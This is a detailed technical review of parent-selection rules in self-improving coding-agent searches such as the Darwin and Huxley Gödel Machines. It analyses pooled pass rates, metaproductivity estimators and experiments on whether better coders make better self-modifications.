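A new agent usually receives a few tests quickly because its distribution is wide and often produces a high draw. After nine failures and no passes, its distribution at the start of a run would be Beta(1, 10), with a 0.6% chance of a draw above 40%. The search would then practically stop testing it, after nine tasks instead of the 60 that an admitted DGM agent would attempt.

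Because the two kinds of draw serve different purposes, the search can keep expanding Y without testing it further if Y scores poorly but has excellent descendants. Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a variant that uses the clade's score to choose which agent to test, and then picks the role and task with the fewest measurements. This variant would expand a weak agent with strong descendants and test it too.

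The search also has to decide whether its next step should be an expansion or an evaluation. If N is the number of evaluations so far and |T| the number of agents in the archive, the HGM expands when

N^α ≥ |T|,

and evaluates otherwise. Wang and colleagues set α = 0.6 in all their experiments. An archive of 10 agents can then grow after 47 evaluations, one of 20 after 148 and one of 50 after 679. A run of 800 evaluations allows about 55 agents, or 15 evaluations per agent on average, and a run of 8,000 allows about 220 agents with 36 evaluations each. The search therefore adds new agents quickly at first and later spends more of its effort on measuring the ones it has.

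Each agent gets so few tests in an 800-evaluation run that most individual scores are very uncertain. To make up for this, the method relies on pooling each agent's results with those of its descendants. Pooling helps least for agents at the ends of branches, because they have no descendants.

### Choosing the final agent

At the end of a run, the HGM returns the best-belief agent, which Wang and colleagues describe as the agent whose distribution of possible utilities has the highest ε percentile. A low percentile is a cautious estimate of an agent's pass rate. For example, if the first percentile is 42%, there is a 1% chance that the true rate is lower.

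The printed formula does not match this description. It selects the agent that maximises

I_ε(1 + passes(a), 1 + failures(a)),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. This function gives the probability that the agent's pass rate is at most ε. Maximising it would favour the worst agents, and with the stated setting of ε = 1 it equals 1 for every agent, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. To obtain a percentile, one needs the inverse of this function. The most sensible reading is that ε = 1 means the first percentile and that the HGM returns the agent for which this value is highest.

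| Results | Pass rate | First percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 32% |
| 34 of 60 | 57% | 42% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 46% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 66% |

On this reading, the rule prefers an agent that has passed 34 of 60 tasks to one that has passed three of three. This guards against very short lucky records, but an agent that has passed five of five would still beat the one with 34 of 60. In most cases the search would soon test such an agent again because of its high score, so the risk mainly concerns agents created near the end of the search's budget.

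The final choice uses only each agent's own results, which is correct because only the returned agent's own utility counts. Descendants affect which agents the search creates, but not whether an ancestor is chosen at the end.

### Running many steps at once

Separating expansion from evaluation also lets the HGM use many processors at once. In the DGM, an agent can't become a parent until its batch of tests is finished. In the asynchronous version of the HGM, which Wang and colleagues used for all their experiments, each processor starts a new step as soon as it finishes one. The algorithm selects each step using the latest results, and its choice between expansion and evaluation also takes into account the steps still running on other processors.

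Few agents exist at the start of the search, so the first ones to finish would receive most of the tests. To avoid this, the program begins by expanding the initial agent five times in parallel.

The other bias is harder to remove. Agents usually finish easy tasks sooner than difficult ones, so an agent's first recorded results come mostly from easy tasks and make it look better than it is. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten evaluated tasks, after which their success rates fell quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after more than 50 evaluations per agent, but agents in an 800-evaluation run average only 15 each.

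This bias could affect every decision that uses the results. A young clade would look better than an older one with the same true pass rate, so the search would favour new branches. A late agent with ten early passes would have a first percentile of 66% and could win the final choice. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the bias changed a decision. Starting each agent on a fixed set of tasks and waiting for all of them to finish before updating its counts would remove most of the bias but leave some processors idle.

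### Relation to tree search and bandit problems

The HGM resembles Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Such a program repeatedly picks a position in a tree of possible moves, adds a new position, estimates its value by playing on from there, and passes the result up to the positions that led to it. The HGM also passes results up to ancestors, but the search could return any agent in its tree, while a game position is only a step toward a result. The HGM also compares all agents directly instead of working down from the root, and it can expand the same agent any number of times because there is no fixed list of moves. Wang and colleagues add that the usual selection rules in tree search aim for a high total reward during the search, whereas here only the final choice matters.

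The rule for when to expand comes from research on bandit problems, in which one repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. In an infinite-armed bandit there are always more arms to try. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) describes the trade-off: sampling more arms makes it more likely that a good one is among them, but harder to tell which is best. In the HGM, an evaluation is another sample of a known arm, and an expansion adds a new one.

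The condition N^α ≥ |T| follows UCB-AIR, a strategy published in 2008. In its theory, the right exponent depends on how rare very good arms are. If the chance that a new arm is within a small distance δ of the best possible one is proportional to δ^β, with β at least 1, the exponent is β/(β + 1). The HGM's value of 0.6 corresponds to β = 1.5. If good modifications are rarer than β = 1.5 implies, the search should create more agents and test each one less.

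The bandit theory assumes that each new arm is drawn independently from the same distribution. But in the HGM, a new agent inherits most of its code from its parent, so its quality depends on which agent the search chose to expand. Pooling relies on this dependence, because a clade's results can predict the next child only if relatives resemble one another. The theory's guarantees therefore don't apply to the HGM, and the right value of α may change during a run as the search moves into better or worse parts of the tree.

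## How far the pooled pass rate matches clade-metaproductivity as defined

CMP is a forecast about the one agent that the search would finally select from a clade, while the pooled pass rate averages past test results from every agent in the clade. The two can differ widely, and the difference affects which agents the HGM expands.

The pooled pass rate does not account for the remaining budget, because its formula contains only past results. Y's CMP is equivalent to 33 passes with three expansions left and to 24 with none, but its pooled pass rate before any expansion is 40.0% in both cases. HGM's multiplier τ does depend on the budget, but it changes only how much chance affects the choice and leaves the estimate unchanged.

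### The best agent and the average agent

If the final selection is perfect, an agent's CMP is at least the true pass rate of the best agent already in its clade, because the search can still return that agent. The pooled pass rate is an average, so it can't exceed the best observed pass rate in the clade. Apart from noise in the tests, the pooled rate therefore tends to underestimate CMP.

The search only needs to rank agents, so the underestimate is harmful only because its size depends on how many weak descendants an agent has. An agent that passes 60% of its tasks and has no descendants has a pooled rate of 60%. If it has two children that pass 30%, and all three have taken the same number of tests, its pooled rate is 40%, although the search can still return an agent that passes 60%.

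Wang and colleagues reply that the HGM tests strong agents more often, which pulls the average towards the maximum. Let w be the share of a clade's tests that went to its best agent. Then

pooled pass rate = w · (best agent's pass rate) + (1 − w) · (pass rate of the others).

The average approaches the maximum only if w approaches 1. The HGM compares all agents in the archive when it chooses which one to test, so members of a clade with no strong agents get few tests, and w stays low. In a clade that contains one of the strongest agents in the tree, w rises higher, but only up to a limit, because an agent attempts each task once and so can have at most 60 results on the 60-task sample.

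Suppose a clade has one agent that passes 36 of 60 tasks and nine others that each pass 6 of 15. The plain average of the ten pass rates is 42%, and the maximum is 60%. The pooled rate is 90/195, or 46%, so giving the best agent four times as many tests as any other closes less than a quarter of the gap between the average and the maximum. The pooled rate would be much closer to the maximum in a long run on a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, for a clade with a clear leader and few other members.

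Using the maximum would cause a different problem, because clades are nested. The initial agent's clade is the whole tree, so its CMP includes progress in every line, and the initial agent can rank above agents that would be more useful to expand. Averaging largely avoids this because the initial agent's pooled rate also includes all the weak agents in the tree. In this respect, departing from the definition probably helps.

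### What the formula implies for the choice of parent

Two consequences follow from the formula by arithmetic alone, although Wang and colleagues do not draw them.

The HGM judges any new agent without descendants by its own score alone, as it does Y before its first expansion.

Also, if the highest-scoring agent in the archive has no children, it has the highest pooled pass rate. Its pooled rate equals its score, and every other clade's rate is a weighted average of scores that are no higher. If the HGM always expanded the agent with the highest pooled rate, it would therefore expand each new top scorer first, just as a greedy rule would. It would depart from that rule only after the top scorer's descendants did worse and pulled its clade's pooled rate below another agent's.

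The same arithmetic limits how far good descendants can help an ancestor. An agent's pooled rate is a weighted average of its own score and its children's pooled rates. If good descendants raise the pooled rate above the agent's own score, at least one child must have a higher pooled rate still, and the search would rank that child above the agent. For example, once Y's first child passes 27 of 60 tasks, Y's rate rises from 40.0% to 42.5%, but the child's is 45.0%. On point estimates, then, descendants can keep an agent from being chosen as the next parent but can't get it chosen. An ancestor with a modest score does get a higher pooled rate when its descendants keep improving, as Wang and colleagues intended, but the search then usually continues from the descendants.

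A line that has merely stopped improving also keeps its lead over an unexpanded agent with a lower score. X's pooled rate stays at 43.3% while its descendants keep passing 26 tasks each, and Y's stays at 40.0% until something expands it.

Thompson sampling reduces these effects. After X has had three such descendants, Y's draw would still exceed X's about a third of the time at the start of a run, though Y would also have to beat the draws of X's descendants to be expanded. So the HGM can discover an agent like Y, but it would first expand Y by chance rather than on evidence of metaproductivity.

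### One tree under every rule

A small tree shows how the rules differ. It omits the initial agent to keep the numbers simple, and every agent in it has attempted 20 tasks. Agent A passes 12 and has two children, A₁, which passes 7, and A₂, which passes 6. Agent B passes 9 and has one child, C, which passes 11.

If cost and speed are equal, SICA picks A, which has the highest score. A's two weak children don't affect this choice.

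The DGM calculates each weight by dividing its S-shaped function of the score by one plus the number of working children. A's weight is 0.731/3 = 0.244, and C's is 0.622/1 = 0.622. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.357 gives the probabilities in the table.

For the HGM, A's clade has 25 passes in 60 tests, B's has 20 in 40, and C's has 11 in 20. At the start of a run, when τ is 1, each distribution is Beta(1 + passes, 1 + failures). The last column gives each agent's chance of having the highest of the five draws, computed by numerical integration.

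| Agent | Own passes (of 20) | DGM: chance of selection | Pooled pass rate | HGM: distribution | HGM: chance of selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 18% | 25/60 = 41.7% | Beta(26, 36) | 5% |
| A₁ | 7 | 13% | 7/20 = 35.0% | Beta(8, 14) | 4% |
| A₂ | 6 | 9% | 6/20 = 30.0% | Beta(7, 15) | 2% |
| B | 9 | 14% | 20/40 = 50.0% | Beta(21, 21) | 31% |
| C | 11 | 46% | 11/20 = 55.0% | Beta(12, 10) | 58% |

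Both the DGM and the HGM favour C, but for different reasons. The DGM has cut A's weight to a third because A has two working children, regardless of their scores. The HGM is less likely to choose A because those children did badly. It has an 11% chance of expanding A or one of A's children, compared with 40% for the DGM. When a tenth of the budget remains and τ is 10, the HGM's chance of expanding C rises to about 86%, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to B.

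A would have lost its lead on point estimates even if its children had been fairly good. After one child, A's clade has 40 results and needs at least 23 passes to stay ahead of C's 55%, so that child would have had to pass at least 11 of its 20.

Neither STOP nor Meta Agent Search involves this choice, because STOP keeps only one improver and Meta Agent Search never selects a parent.

Moving away from A is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. A's two children passed 13 of 40 tasks between them, while A passed 12 of 20, which suggests that A's modifications tend to do harm. But two children are a small sample of what an agent can produce. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), the DGM usually starts a modification from one of the parent's unresolved tasks, drawn at random. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the HGM's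 modifications as also based on a single failed attempt. A's children may therefore have scored poorly because of the two failures they happened to start from.

When HGM chooses an agent to test, it draws from A's own results, Beta(13, 9), so A is still the most likely agent to get the next test. Suppose A gets 40 more tests and keeps passing 60% of them. A's clade then has 49 passes in 100 tests, which is still below C's 55%. On a 60-task benchmark, A has no tasks left at that point, so further testing of A can't raise the pooled rate, even though A is the best agent in the tree.

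If the search ended immediately, A would have the higher CMP under perfect selection, because it would be the best agent to return. With several expansions left, C may well be better. If each further modification in B's line added one pass, its best agent would match A after one modification and beat it after two. The pooled rates would be 41.7% and 50.0% in both situations.

### Estimators closer to the definition

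To test their estimate, Wang and colleagues needed something to compare it with, and they used the best descendant. For each agent, after a run, they computed

empirical CMP(a) = max of passes(a′) / (passes(a′) + failures(a′)), over all descendants a′ of a, excluding a itself.

In the small tree this gives 35% for A and 55% for B, while C has no value yet. It is closer to the definition than an average, and leaving out the agent's own score means it measures what the agent led to. But if a search used it to choose parents, luck would inflate the values. If ten descendants all have a true pass rate of 40% and 15 tests each, the best observed rate will be about 60% on average. This rate tends to rise with the number of descendants, so the rule would favor large clades even when they were no better than small ones. Pooling all 150 results would give roughly 40%, with much less noise. A cautious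 compromise might take the clade member with the highest first percentile, which is how the HGM seems to choose its final agent.

The best descendant's performance also doesn't show how much the ancestor contributed to it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this in *Hyperagents*. Their system extends the DGM by letting agents rewrite the procedure that produces modifications. To choose agents to carry over to a new domain, they took the largest gain that any descendant had achieved over the agent and discounted it by the number of generations in between, because they reason that an improvement many steps later is less directly attributable to the original agent.

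By this measure B gains 10 points before discounting, while A's best child scores 25 points below A. The gain is a better indication of the ability to improve than the level of the scores, but an agent that scored badly by chance will seem to have improved descendants, because their scores are likely to be closer to the true rate. Gains are also usually easier from a low starting point. Since the search aims to produce a good final agent, a selection rule would need to combine the gain with the level already reached.

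*Beyond the Node* also pools results, but its search discounts them by a factor of 0.8 for each level they pass up the tree, so a result ten generations down would count for about a tenth as much as the agent's own. Applied to passes and failures in the small tree, this factor would raise A's rate from 41.7% to 43.1% and lower B's from 50.0% to 49.4%. The discount moves the estimate back towards the agent's own score, whereas CMP gives a distant descendant full value, so the argument for discounting is about assigning credit, not about matching the definition more closely.

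Credit is harder to assign when one line borrows from another. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* keeps the HGM's distributions for choosing agents but changes how they modify themselves. In one kind of modification, the agent studies how an agent from another line attempted the same task and adapts what worked. Liu and colleagues attach the new agent to only one of the two lines. If it succeeds, that line's pooled rate rises, but the agent that supplied the idea gets no credit. CMP has the same limitation because it also counts only descendants.

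A closer estimator would also have to include the remaining budget. It could start from the best score in a clade and add the improvement its record suggests for the remaining expansions, with a large allowance for error. In *Hyperagents*, the initial agent is told how many iterations remain when it modifies itself, so it could in principle choose long-term changes early and immediate gains late. But the rule for choosing parents stays fixed in the main experiments and does not use this number.

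None of these measures helps with an agent that has no descendants, so two 2026 papers use the code itself for such agents. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, a linear formula scores a proposed change before anyone runs it, using the parent's pass rate and eight numbers that summarise the text of the change. The paper fits the formula to 96 earlier changes with known results. It then compares the formula with the HGM's rule for choosing parents and with a version of the formula that uses only the parent's pass rate, in twelve runs each. The tests are Polyglot and HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems.

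| Model and benchmark | Formula with the code change | HGM's rule | Parent's pass rate only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 86.6% | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 65.2% | 64.0% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 87.0% | 85.1% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 28.4% | 25.7% | 23.0% |

The formula has the highest mean in all four settings, but its lead over HGM's rule is small. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points. More importantly, the formula learns to predict the changed agent's own score rather than its metaproductivity. To predict metaproductivity, it would need training examples labelled with the results of later descendants, which take far more resources to collect.

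The experiment gives weak evidence that pooling can work without the extra weight a soft maximum gives the best agent. Every agent in it attempts the same number of tasks, so HGM's pooled rate is a plain average, yet HGM's rule beat the parent-only rule in every setting. The evidence is weak because HGM's rule tested 144 or 176 new agents per run, while the other two methods tested only 24, having spent most of their evaluations on the 96 training examples.

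Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, have a language model judge the code instead. The judge compares each new agent with up to ten strong agents from the archive, and a statistical model turns the wins and losses into a ranking. The chance that the search chooses agent i as a parent is proportional to

exp(−α · r_b(i) − β · r_a(i)) · (1 + v_i)^(−η).

Here r_b is the agent's rank according to the judge, r_a is its rank by benchmark score, and v is the number of times the search has already chosen it. The constants α, β and η set how much each part counts. With η = 1, the last factor has the same form as the DGM's, except that it also counts expansions that produced a broken agent. Until an agent's test results are in, the search uses its parent's score.

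A judge that reads code might recognise the value of Y's log-sorting tool before the search expands Y, when no benchmark score can show it. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, compared with $6 for a 50-task Polyglot evaluation. Fu and colleagues also object that the HGM tests agents on randomly drawn tasks, so one agent can look better than another because it drew easier tasks. They use the same 50 tasks for every agent.

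Their best agent scored 31.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 30.5% for the HGM with the same coding model, a difference of one or two tasks out of 225. Their search used about a third less computing time. The result shows that a search can reach a similar score without using descendants' results to judge their ancestors, but not that the judge forecasts later value better than the pooled rate.

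A more direct way to measure metaproductivity is to let an agent produce descendants and test them. *Hyperagents* defines such a measure, called improvement@k. A fixed modifying agent starts from a given task-solving agent and produces up to k new ones. The best new agent is chosen on separate validation tasks, and improvement@k is its test score minus the starting agent's. Keeping the modifying agent fixed isolates its skill at improving other agents, but leaves out any later improvement in that skill, which CMP includes.

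The experiments used k = 50 and repeated each measurement five times. At the DGM's cost of about $275 per new agent on SWE-bench, measuring one agent this way would cost nearly $70,000, which is too expensive for choosing parents during a search. But on a cheap benchmark, researchers could measure a few dozen agents and check which of the cheaper estimates ranks them best.

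## Whether better coding agents make better changes to themselves

Wang and colleagues ran a check of this kind that took much less compute, because it used only the search trees from finished runs of SICA, the DGM and the HGM. They compared each system's estimate of an agent's later value with the best result among that agent's descendants. They conclude that an agent's coding score predicts its later value only weakly, and that the pooled pass rate predicts it much better. If they are right, SICA and the DGM rest on the poor assumption that a better coding agent reliably makes better changes to itself.

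### The correlation study

The target is the agent's empirical CMP, which is the observed pass rate of its best descendant. For SICA and the DGM, the estimate is the agent's own pass rate. For the HGM, it is the pooled pass rate, but this includes the best descendant's test results, which also determine the target. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the HGM estimate only from the agent's other branches, leaving out the agent's own results and the whole branch, starting from the agent's child, that contains the best descendant.

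In the small tree used earlier, agent A has two children, which pass 7 and 6 of 20 tasks, so its target is 35%. Removing A's own results and those of the better child leaves 6 of 20, an estimate of 30%. Agent B's only child passes 11 of 20, so B's target is 55%, but removing B's own results and its child's leaves none. The adjusted estimate exists only for agents with at least two children, so B drops out of the study even though its target is higher than A's.

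The table gives the Pearson correlations between estimate and target. A Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The weighted version gives more weight to agents whose estimates are based on more test results.

| Estimate | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
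| Own pass rate (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own pass rate (DGM) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Adjusted pooled pass rate (HGM) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The HGM's estimate has the highest correlation in every column. The estimate comes from an agent's other branches, so a high correlation means that the results of some branches help to predict the best result in another. Pooling depends on related agents resembling each other in this way, so the study gives it some support, but the study is much weaker as a comparison of the three estimates.

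### Problems with the comparison

The correlations almost certainly come from three different trees. SICA and the DGM both use an agent's own pass rate as the estimate, so their unweighted correlations would match if they came from the same tree, but they differ. SICA's weighted and unweighted correlations are also identical, as expected on SICA's own tree, where every agent takes the same number of tests. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the pooled rate on one tree with the agent's own score on two others, and any difference between the trees could affect the result. They could have run a much better test by calculating both estimates for the same agents on the HGM's tree, but they do not report one.

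The samples are also small, and Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the correlations come from the same runs as their comparison of final scores, SICA's correlation of 0.444 on SWE-bench rests on at most five agents. That run stopped making progress after 360 evaluations because of repeated errors. At 60 tasks per agent, this amounts to six agents, at most five of which can have descendants. With five independent points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.72 to 0.95. The HGM's tree had about 55 agents after 800 evaluations, and at most 27 of them can have two or more children. With 27 independent points, the interval for its correlation of 0.512 runs from 0.16 to 0.75, which includes both of the other unweighted SWE-bench values. The unweighted lead on Polyglot is too large to dismiss because of sample size.

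The points in these correlations are not independent, because clades are nested. The best agent in a tree is the best descendant of all its ancestors, so those ancestors all have the same target. Weighting makes this worse by giving the most influence to the oldest ancestors, whose clades overlap the most. Weighting raises HGM's correlation from 0.512 to 0.778 on SWE-bench and lowers it from 0.873 to 0.626 on Polyglot. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that a few agents largely determine the result.

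SICA is an extreme case because the best agent so far makes every change. Each new leader is therefore a child of the previous one, and the agents with descendants form a single line. Scores rise along this line, but every agent on it has the same best descendant, except possibly the last, whose best descendant can only be worse. If SICA always chose the best agent by pass rate alone, its correlation could not be positive. The reported values are positive, so the runs or the calculation must have differed from this description, perhaps because several modifications ran at the same time. Wang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

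Another problem is that the study calculates the HGM's estimate after the run, from results that mostly did not exist when the search was choosing which agents to expand. An agent's own score in SICA or the DGM is at least mostly available before the agent has any children, so the study compares a judgement in hindsight with a forecast. It also leaves out the hardest decision for the HGM, the first expansion of an agent like Y, because an agent without children has no adjusted estimate. A fairer test would freeze the counts at a given moment and compare them only with descendants that appeared later.

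The search can also make its estimate look better. It expands clades with high pooled rates more often, so these clades gain more members, which tends to raise their best observed score. The head start from easy tasks may have a similar effect, because it can inflate both a young clade's pooled rate and its best score. Wang and colleagues do not state a minimum number of tests for the best descendant, so an agent that has passed three of three tasks could set the target for all its ancestors.

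### What the low correlations mean

The correlations between an agent's own score and its best descendant's result range from 0.27 to 0.44. In a straight-line fit, the score would account for 8% to 20% of the variation in that result. This is a weak relationship, but there are three reasons to think the real one is stronger.

One possible explanation is noise in the tests. If agents' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and a 60-task test adds a standard error of 6.5 points, only about 37% of the variation in observed scores is real. If later value is measured with equal noise, even a perfect correlation between true ability and true later value would appear as only about 0.37. These figures are illustrative, but they show that correlations like those in the table could appear without any mismatch between coding ability and metaproductivity.

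SICA and the DGM choose parents by score, so agents with low scores rarely have descendants and rarely enter the calculation. This narrows the range of scores, which usually lowers a correlation. Similarly, height predicts little about success among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall.

Third, a larger model made the modifications and a smaller one attempted the benchmark tasks. These were GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench, and Qwen3-Coder models with 480 billion and 30 billion parameters on Polyglot. The scores therefore have the same weakness as those from the DGM's Polyglot run, which also used different models for the two roles. A reminder to run the tests before finishing might help GPT-5 mini a great deal and GPT-5 hardly at all, which would weaken the link between an agent's score and its skill at self-modification. This difference would do less harm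 to an estimate based on relatives' scores, because the smaller model produced both those scores and the target.

The study therefore leaves the DGM's assumption in doubt without refuting it. It also measures the quality of an agent's descendants, which depends on both the agent's starting level and its skill at making changes. Isolating that skill requires changing which agent makes the modifications while keeping the rest of the search the same.

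### Keeping the first agent as the modifier

Zhang and colleagues did this with a version of the DGM in which the initial agent makes every modification. The archive still grows and the search still draws parents from it, but the parents no longer edit their own code. An improvement to a parent's editing tools therefore can't help with the next modification.

| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
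| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent, initial agent makes all changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent, each parent changes itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The version with a fixed modifier achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, so about 60% of the improvement did not require a better modifier. According to Zhang and colleagues, this version improved in the early iterations, but its gains soon tapered off. The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot are the best available evidence that improved agents make better changes.

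The share of new agents that still worked supports this. On SWE-bench, 41 of the DGM's 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit a codebase, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) under the fixed modifier. If each attempt were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. The true probability is higher because agents in the same line share code. But the gap also has a plausible cause, since the later agents' string-replacement tools should make accidental damage less likely.

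Zhang and colleagues give only one score for the fixed modifier on each benchmark. Its Polyglot score of 28.0% is far below the scores of the full DGM's three runs, which differed little. The variation between fixed-modifier runs is unknown, but it would have to be much larger than the full DGM's to explain a gap this large. They give no comparable measure of variation for SWE-bench.

The Polyglot result fits poorly with the idea that coding scores measure how well an agent modifies itself. With Claude, the model that made the modifications, the best evolved agent scored barely higher than the initial one, yet letting agents modify themselves added 10 points. The evolved agents may have become better at something Polyglot hardly tests, such as changing a large repository without breaking it. Or the run with a fixed modifier may have scored low by chance.

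This experiment supports the claim that evolved agents are better modifiers than the first agent. The DGM's choice of parents depends on a stronger claim, that among evolved agents the one with the higher score is usually the better modifier. The experiment can't establish this because it compares the first agent with all the later ones together. Individual STOP runs sometimes got worse from one round to the next, which is a reason not to assume that every gain in score makes the next change better.

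### Finding the fault and repairing it

A modification can fail because the agent chose the wrong thing to change or because it made the change badly. Liu and colleagues separate the two in a simple mathematical model. An agent consists of many parts, each of which is right or wrong, and it passes a task only if all the parts that the task depends on are right. A failure therefore shows that at least one of these parts is wrong, but not which one. The probability that a modification fixes a fault is

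p = s · Pr(the part chosen for repair is really wrong),

where s is the probability that the agent repairs a faulty part once it has chosen it.

Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts, two of which are faulty, and the agent picks one at random to repair. If s, its chance of repairing a faulty part correctly, is 0.9, then p, its chance of both picking a faulty part and repairing it, is 0.18. A perfect programmer would raise p only to 0.20. If comparing the failure with another attempt narrows the ten suspects to four, with both faulty parts still among them, p rises to 0.45. Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons help in their model, but they assume that the comparison is sound, which is the main thing that needs to be established. The model still shows why better coding skill may add little to self-modification, since an agent that is already good at making repairs fails mostly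 by choosing the wrong part to repair.

The fixed-modifier experiment mainly tests s, because in both versions o1 chooses the change with a prompt that the agents cannot edit.

### Making the modification procedure editable

*Hyperagents*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, removes this restriction. It argues that the DGM's assumption should hold only when the agent's task is coding, because only then does skill at the task align with skill at self-modification. If the task were writing poetry, better poems would not be evidence that the agent had become better at editing its own code.

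A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent modifies the whole program, including itself. In the first version, the task agent makes one model call and returns the answer, and the meta agent receives an instruction to modify any part of the code, along with the location of earlier test results. Both parts can then change, but the search procedure around them remains close to the DGM's.

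On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score over five runs rose from 8.4% for the initial agent to 26.7% for the best one. The DGM gained a similar number of points using a diagnosis prompt written for coding, so the editable procedure did about as well without such a prompt.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the fixed-modifier test on two tasks where coding skill is not the goal, with five runs of each version. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In reward design, the agent writes a function that rewards a simulated four-legged robot for certain movements, and is scored on what the robot learns. The table gives median test scores with 95% intervals.

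| Task | Initial agent | Initial meta agent makes all changes | Meta agent can change itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) |
| Reward design | 0.060 | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The paper-review gap, from 0 to 0.710, overstates how much the agent's judgement improved. The initial agent scores zero because it doesn't answer in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early progress was learning that format. An evolved agent recorded in its notes that one version accepted 94% of papers and was right 52% of the time. An agent can therefore get most of the way to 0.710 with correctly formatted answers and very little judgement.

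Reward design gives a better comparison because the initial agent sometimes produced a working function. The fixed meta agent achieved about half of the gain there, not far from the 60% in the DGM's experiments. So in both papers, an improving modifier seems to matter, but a fixed one can achieve much of the gain.

### Carrying a modifier to a new task

The same paper uses a metric called improvement@k to measure how well an agent improves other agents. A fixed meta agent produces up to k new agents from an initial task agent, and improvement@k is the gain in test score from the initial agent to the best new one.

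Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and reward design and tested them on a new task, grading solutions to math Olympiad problems. The score is the share of solutions to which the agent gives the same grade as human experts. They carried over one hyperagent from each of five runs, chosen by its descendants' discounted gains rather than its own score. They also tried carrying over only one of the hyperagent's two parts, and used k = 50 throughout.

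| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median improvement@50 (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The initial and evolved hyperagents both started with a median score of 0.0 on grading, but after 50 modifications the evolved ones reached 0.630 while the initial ones remained at 0.0. The starting scores therefore did not predict the difference in later value. This is a clearer example of the mismatch that Wang and colleagues describe than their correlation study provides, but it comes from a task other than coding, and nobody claimed that task skill and self-modification skill coincide outside coding.

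The evolved meta agents had gained some features much like change Y's log-sorting tool. One recorded scores across generations and calculated whether they were improving. Another stored notes on which versions had done best, which changes had gone too far and what to try next. These features help an agent decide what to change, and a task agent that grades one solution at a time has no use for them.

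The starting score of zero is again a problem, because it comes from the same failure to answer in the required format, and some of the 0.630 comes from fixing the format. The initial meta agent usually didn't manage this in 50 attempts, so the evolved ones were clearly better at something useful, but the size of the gap probably exaggerates how much better they would be at improving an agent that already worked. Zhang and colleagues also started from a working, human-designed grader, and a search with a transferred meta agent raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. They report no run from that grader with the initial meta agent, so it is unclear how much of the four-point gain depended on the transfer.

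Agents from a version of the DGM that people had adapted to paper review and reward design had an improvement@50 of 0.0 (0.0–0.010). Zhang and colleagues conclude that these agents had not learned a general skill of improving agents. That may be right, but the DGM's fixed procedure for choosing changes may also partly explain the result, because the agents had to use it and nobody had adapted it to grading.

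Improvement@k measures metaproductivity more directly than clade statistics do. Each modifier gets the same task and the same number of attempts, and changing the modifier and the starting agent separately distinguishes the modifier's skill from the starting agent's quality. In a search tree, a clade's strong results may come from a good starting point, extra expansions or luck. Improvement@k still covers only part of CMP, which also reflects the agent's starting level.

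The experiment also supports judging agents by their descendants' results, since the agents that Zhang and colleagues chose for their descendants' gains were good modifiers on a new task. But the researchers did not transfer a comparison group chosen by score to that task, so the highest-scoring hyperagents might have done just as well. To settle the question for coding, researchers could take a few dozen DGM or HGM agents with different scores, have each modify the same agent the same number of times, and check whether the better coders produced larger gains. None of these papers reports such a test.

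The advantage of starting with an evolved modifier became small in a longer search. Zhang and colleagues also ran 200 iterations on grading, letting the meta agents continue to change themselves. The best agents scored 0.640 (0.550–0.720) when the search started from the evolved hyperagents and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) when it started from the initial one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The initial hyperagent had time to develop a better modifier of its own, so starting with an evolved one helped far more when the search had 50 modifications left than when it had 200.

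## Whether choosing the parent differently explains the gains

A better estimate of later value is useful only if it leads the search to a better final agent. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the final agents of SICA, the DGM and the HGM, using the same initial agent and models and a limit of 800 evaluations. The HGM's agent scored highest on both benchmarks.

| | SWE-bench tasks passed (of 60) | CPU-hours | Polyglot tasks passed (of 59) | CPU-hours |
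| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial agent | 24 (40.0%) | – | 12 (20.3%) | – |
| SICA | 30 (50.0%) | Did not finish | 15 (25.4%) | 572 |
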